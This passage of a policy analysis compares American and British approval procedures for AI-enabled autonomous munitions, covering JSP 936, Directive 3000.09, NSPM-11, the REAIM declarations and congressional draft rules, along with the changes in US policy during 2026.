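Suppose Britain also wants to buy the munition. The UK Ministry of Defence set out its policy in the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and a companion statement. Its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, gives the instructions for carrying out that policy. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no revised edition appears to be public.

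JSP 936 applies to anything that uses AI, from personnel software to weapons. The project team rates the ethical risk by its likelihood and impact, after allowing for safeguards, and the rating determines who approves the project. The Army could approve a project with a minor or moderate risk itself, while one with a major risk would go to a defence-wide body such as the committee that approves investments. A project with a critical risk would go to the second most senior civil servant in the ministry or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that produces "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, merits special attention, and the team must refer it to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough.

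The American procedure sends every non-exempt autonomous weapon to the same senior officials for approval, whereas under the British one, who approves a weapon depends on a judgment about its risk. A British team that trusted its safeguards could rate the munition as moderate risk and keep the decision within the Army.

The British team would have to define the conditions in which the software works, and test it throughout that range, including at the limits. It would also have to show that the munition behaves safely outside those conditions, for instance if snow covers the vehicles. JSP 936 requires limits on a system's behaviour, such as limits on area, time and function, which suits a munition with a search box and a clock. The team would also have to state where people exercise control and who is accountable. If the munition behaved unacceptably in service, the forces would have to withdraw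 it until an authority at the appropriate level had reviewed it.

None of this rules out a weapon that finds its own targets. The ministry writes that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and expects that developers could modify most concepts to comply.

Britain would also have to review the weapon's legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has been a party to the protocol since 1998. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so the Pentagon bases its reviews on its own policy. Lawyers in both countries would ask whether crews can direct the munition at military targets and limit its effects. British lawyers would also have to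 apply the protocol's rules, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and might read them more strictly than American lawyers read customary law. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review or share it with allies.

Those steps apply if Britain buys the munition. If the United States keeps it, Article 36 probably does not require Britain to review it, because Britain has neither acquired nor adopted it. JSP 936 goes further than the American Directive here. When Britain is to "make use of" AI developed abroad, JSP 936 requires a statement of ethical assurance, and a designated senior officer must be satisfied, directly or through delegates, that the AI meets British policy.

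JSP 936 does not explain whether a British commander who includes an American munition in a plan is using it. British gunners would more clearly be using it if they fired at vehicles its software had identified, because JSP 936 covers the outputs of AI as well as the AI itself. The ministry concedes that how to achieve ethical and technical interoperability with partners is "a live discussion".

### Passing one procedure and failing the other

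Small changes to the example can make the two procedures differ. The British column assumes that Britain wants to use the munition or rely on its outputs.

| Change to the example | American rules | British rules |
|---|---|---|
| None: a small area, thirty minutes | Could pass both senior reviews | Could pass, because limits set in advance can count as human involvement |
| A search area forty kilometres wide, for six hours | Could pass if officials still found the level of human judgment appropriate | Might fail, because commanders could not foresee what would enter the area |
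| An urgent need, with a waiver from the Deputy Secretary | Can enter service without senior review | Could fail, because JSP 936 has no matching waiver for foreign AI |
| The Pentagon withholds its test results | No effect | Could fail for lack of evidence |
| The munition homes on radar signals and uses no AI | Still needs both senior reviews | JSP 936 does not apply, but a purchase still needs a legal review |

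Missing evidence is the most likely problem for a real battlegroup. The munition may be excellent and its American reviewers thorough, but the British officer needs to see the evidence. The Pentagon would want to protect test results that reveal how to fool the software. Where security prevents full access, JSP 936 allows other ways of gaining enough understanding, perhaps a joint trial or a summary of error rates. In late 2024 the Pentagon was preparing online guides to responsible AI for its own officials and for allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. A shared checklist would make reviews easier to compare, but someone would still have to release the completed answers.

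The gap in the third row may be narrower for urgent purchases. JSP 936 lets British teams tailor requirements they cannot meet, after assessing the extra risk. In May 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel also discussed how the process for urgent purchases might need to change for AI (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024).

A British commander with doubts would still have several options. Governments keep ultimate command of the troops they lend to NATO and can attach national limits, known as caveats, to their use. Within those limits, the commander decides on the battlegroup's plan and could use artillery guided by a human observer instead of the munition. A less restrictive option would be to shrink the search area, keep British vehicles out of it, and allow launches only when the radio link works and the crew confirms each target. Requiring the crew's confirmation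 would temporarily make the munition a semi-autonomous weapon, but also much less useful against an enemy that jams radios.

The commander could not order the Americans to use the weapon beyond its US approval. The Directive requires American commanders to use a weapon in line with its testing and approval, so the US unit would have to refuse a mission against, say, supply trucks. The stricter rule therefore tends to prevail in a mixed force, whichever country it comes from. This protects both governments only if each knows the other's limits before the fighting starts.

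### Signs of a procedure only on paper

The American review has named officials, criteria and a flowchart, but outsiders cannot see how it is applied. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security reads the Directive as showing that the armed forces do not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use. It knows of no report to the contrary, but also of no official statement that settles the matter. The public therefore cannot tell whether the senior reviewers have rejected many weapons or never received a request. Legislators should be able to learn more from the reports to Congress.

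Britain is more open about its gaps. JSP 936's covering note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. JSP 936's second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources* on AI Knowledge Tree, a site developed with the ministry's research laboratory. The ministry's AI centre has since produced a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as a step-by-step guide for industry.

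In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published a year after JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence judged its implementation of responsible AI to be "at a formative stage". Organisations from the Royal Navy to the ministry's police have appointed responsible senior officers, and more than half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. But these officers do not test or certify systems, so the one who has to be satisfied with the American munition would depend on specialists, and several organisations are still short of them.

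JSP 936 requires the forces to monitor an AI system's performance after it enters service, but *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that this duty is not yet reflected in concrete contract terms. If a software update made the munition worse at telling tanks from tractors, the British Army would be required to notice, but its supplier might not have to hand over the data the Army needed to do so.

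## Whether the commitments hold when a government changes policy

No court enforces what these governments promised each other about military AI, so the promises matter only if a government still follows them when it wants to act differently. The United States changed course in 2026, while NATO and Britain kept their principles. The United States declined to sign a new international text on military AI, demanded that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use, and ordered an update to Directive 3000.09.

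### Who has endorsed what

Counting the United States, 32 states had endorsed the Political Declaration by 1 November 2023 and 46 by the middle of that month. The State Department listed 58 by late 2024, including most NATO members. A government can endorse the declaration without showing that it reviews or tests its weapons, so the total is a poor measure of compliance.

Changes in support are easier to see at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), because each produces a new text that states can accept or refuse. More than 50 countries endorsed the text from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. Only 40 had endorsed the text from A Coruña, Spain, by late February 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. That text was the first of the three that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

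Thirty-five of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration on the day, according to a Reuters story carried by Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). One of the declaration's 20 principles affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands among the signatories.

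Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The drop in signatures therefore reflects diplomatic tension as much as views on AI. The American refusal also did not undo earlier US commitments, including the Political Declaration and NATO's principles, which both already cover human responsibility. But for the first time in the series, Britain and other leading allies signed a text on military AI that the United States refused to sign.

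### The American change of course

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy calling for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. The strategy also required the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit any lawful use. This requirement brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

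On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but that in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one made under a different law.

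The Pentagon did not break a promise to its allies here, since neither NATO's principles nor the Political Declaration gives suppliers a say in how armed forces use their products. But a supplier's terms are a restraint that the Pentagon cannot rewrite by itself, and without them, limits on military use depend more on the law and on the Pentagon's own policies.

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June, changed those policies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept the language on human accountability, but dropped layers of review before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. It prohibits any company from having the ability to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or to materially modify it without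 the government's approval.

NSPM-11 is not a list of ethical principles, but it does set out what the administration expects of military AI. Compared with NATO's six principles, it covers some subjects well and others barely at all:

| NATO principle | Nearest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI must operate under "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance"; no specific mention of international law |
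| Responsibility and accountability | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, in a clause about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy |
| Explainability and traceability | None |
| Reliability | AI must be reliable and robust, with rigorous testing |
| Governability | AI must be controllable, so that people can monitor it and take corrective action |
| Bias mitigation | A ban on embedding "ideological bias"; nothing on unintended bias |

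The gaps in NSPM-11 do not repeal anything in the 2023 Directive, which reproduces all five Pentagon AI principles, including those on traceability and unintended bias, and requires that relevant staff be able to audit and explain weapon technology. But the new version of the Directive has to be consistent with NSPM-11, which gives the drafters no reason to keep those passages. If the drafters removed them, the United States would still have endorsed similar words at NATO, but the Directive would no longer apply them to American weapons.

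### The missing update

The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the Directive. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. No newer version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new guidance on military AI may be secret.

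It matters to allies whether the update is late or secret. If it is late, the 2023 text still governs American weapons, and a British officer can read it. But if a secret text has replaced it, an officer who relies on the 2023 text would be following rules that no longer apply.

NSPM-11 also requires a yearly review of the Directive, whose first version lasted ten years. Annual review makes sense for a fast-moving technology, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy could be outdated within six months. But allies took years to agree on common wording, and they would find it hard to keep their rules aligned with an American text that might change every year.

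Accounts differ even on what the current Directive requires. A Pentagon official, citing the Directive, told NOTUS that department policy includes "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the human judgment that the Directive requires can end with the decision to deploy the weapon. The text supports the latter reading, since a review for autonomous weapons would make little sense if an operator had to approve every attack.

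The official may have been describing current practice, or using "in the loop" loosely to cover the decision to launch. Either way, an ally should not treat the statement as a rule. Small Wars Journal also assumed that such a rule exists when it suggested that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements" for lethal ones. The Directive does not require a human in the loop for lethal systems.

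Outside analysts want the Directive to be clearer or broader. Just Security argued in July that its definitions should be updated but not overhauled. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a large gap, because the 2023 Directive may not cover software that picks targets for someone else to attack.

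### What has changed in the field

The use of that kind of software has grown without any change to the Directive. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that AI chose the school, but NATO's principles on reliability and traceability are supposed to prevent this kind of error, and the Directive's senior reviews were not designed for this kind of software.

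There is much less evidence about autonomous weapons themselves. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon discloses little about its reviews. Nobody outside government can tell whether the Pentagon has fielded more autonomous weapons since June. A new version of the Directive would not show this either, since a looser policy might precede new weapons by years.

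The organisation that would field them is changing faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", and that a team preparing for it is to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Under the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

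This way of working could conflict with the 2023 Directive, which requires a new senior review after a substantial change. Suppose engineers at the front retrain a drone's software every week as the enemy changes its camouflage. Each correction would be too small to trigger a review, but a month of them might add up to a different weapon. An update to the Directive could sensibly specify how much the software may change before officials must look again. It could also leave that decision to the new command, which would then be judging software it had developed itself.

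Policy can also weaken without anyone rewriting it. The Directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for implementing responsible AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office found nearly half of that plan unfinished and the responsible office 70% understaffed. Bureaucracy Times is a little-known site, so its summary deserves some caution.

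### Questions and draft rules in Congress

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, raised the risk to allies in a letter to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11. He warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then restrict US access to bases or airspace. An adversary that understood this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

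Gallego asked six questions, including whether and how often the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons deployed in or passing through their territory. The British commander in the imagined battlegroup would lack this information. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after he sent the letter, and no reply appears to have become public since.

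The Senate Armed Services Committee took a more forceful approach. On 10 June it finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the Directive's review process into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. The language largely follows a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Weapons would have to:

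- allow operators to supervise them, and to intervene or stop them;
- have a fail-safe that returns them to manual control;
- give operators adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It accepts autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

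The Arms Control Association describes the draft as elaborating on "appropriate levels of human judgment", while NOTUS objects that it does not specify what that judgment would look like. Both have a point, because the draft lists features that a machine must have but does not state how much a commander should know before launching it.

A munition might keep searching for tanks after jamming cuts its radio link, when its crew can no longer supervise or stop it. The Pentagon's 2023 Directive and British policy could both accept this if the limits on search area and time were tight enough. Under a strict reading of the Senate draft, the munition might have to stop searching when it lost contact. If the draft became law and was read that way, American law would be stricter than British policy, the opposite of what allies might expect from the past year.

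The committee's rules are not law. According to a Washington Sun story on chip exports, Congress was still deciding in early December 2026 what to put in the defence bill. Even if the rules survive, the Pentagon's operational testing office would be responsible for testing them, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### NATO and Britain

NATO has not revised its AI principles in response to any of this. NATO's overview of its innovation work, updated on 30 November 2026, lists all six and calls the Review Board the focal point for governing responsible AI. It also lists four aims for AI, with faster adoption first and responsible use second, the reverse of their order in the 2021 strategy. The new order fits the alliance's recent decisions, though the overview is a web page and not a new strategy.

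The most important of these is the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which allied leaders endorsed at The Hague in 2025. Under it, allies aim to bring new technological products into their armed forces within 24 months at most. The plan offers governments shared objectives and best practices to help them improve their procedures, commit resources and "accept risk". The overview does not specify which risks. A defence ministry can reasonably risk buying a useless product to save time, but it is harder to justify fielding a weapon that may mistake a school bus for a rocket launcher.

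In principle, the plan and the principles are compatible. Two years is enough time to test many systems, and the plan also calls for NATO approval standards that build trust. In 2026 leaders added an initiative to invest over $40 billion in defences against drones over five years, with a marketplace for "NATO-tested" systems. But the plan's two years are a deadline, and NATO has not yet announced that its responsible AI standard is finished. Officials who are short of time will probably put the deadline first, because their superiors are more likely to ask about it.

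Britain has changed its policy less than the United States has. It signed the A Coruña text when the United States did not, and JSP 936 still requires assurance for foreign AI that British forces use. The American change therefore makes British assurance more important. If the Pentagon shortened its testing, the designated British officer would have less evidence but would still have to be satisfied. Britain would have to do more testing itself, accept a weaker assurance case, or avoid some American systems.

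### Speed, voluntary norms and binding law

The administration argues for speed on moral as well as military grounds. NSPM-11 blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI, and argues that rivals use it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also presents AI as protecting American troops and sparing civilians through more precise attacks. If that is right, every month of unnecessary review leads to avoidable deaths. Hegseth concludes from Ukraine that the ability to adapt matters more than any particular drone.

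This argument is most persuasive for defences against drones, because soldiers die when those arrive too late. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to speed up the approval of such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

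It is a weaker argument for loosening Directive 3000.09, which already exempts many of these weapons from senior review. There is also little sign that the review delayed other weapons in its early years. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Supporters of an update could answer that developers may have avoided designs that would need review, or that testing and paperwork cause most of the delay. Both are plausible, but the first is hard to measure, and the second is a reason to add testers.

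Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the policy at the Pentagon, is not especially worried about an update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to prioritise reliability in the weapons they deploy. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, but they have less reason to care about what their allies need, such as access to test results or a common definition of autonomy.

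The case for voluntary norms is that governments can endorse them now without ratification, revise them as technology changes, and include systems other than weapons. Dawn reports that at A Coruña, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. He argued that how fast Russia and China are moving makes it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. A voluntary norm suits a government in that position because joining carries little risk.

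A government risks little by withdrawing from these commitments, which is why critics want binding law. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, sees the power to waive senior reviews in urgent cases as a significant loophole in the American policy. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a forum of legislators from allied countries, has called for a convention. A House of Lords committee that reported on AI in weapons in December 2023 wanted governments to reach an effective international agreement quickly, and cared less whether it was a treaty.

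A treaty would give allies more reliable commitments, but only if the United States, Russia and China joined it. Without them, it would mostly restrain states that were already willing to restrain themselves. The United States has never ratified the 1977 protocol that requires legal weapons reviews, and it declined to sign even a non-binding text at A Coruña. Supporters of a treaty can reply that it would still bind Britain and other European allies, and give them a legal reason to refuse an American weapon that did not meet its terms.

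The Senate draft points to a third possibility, a national law, which other countries would not have to sign. Horowitz is not very worried about the Directive, but he thinks Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions on force into law. A president could not then remove it by memorandum, as Trump removed the Biden administration's rules in June. Such a law would not entitle allies to see test results or to be told about a weapon on their territory, but it would make the American commitments much harder to change in 90 days.
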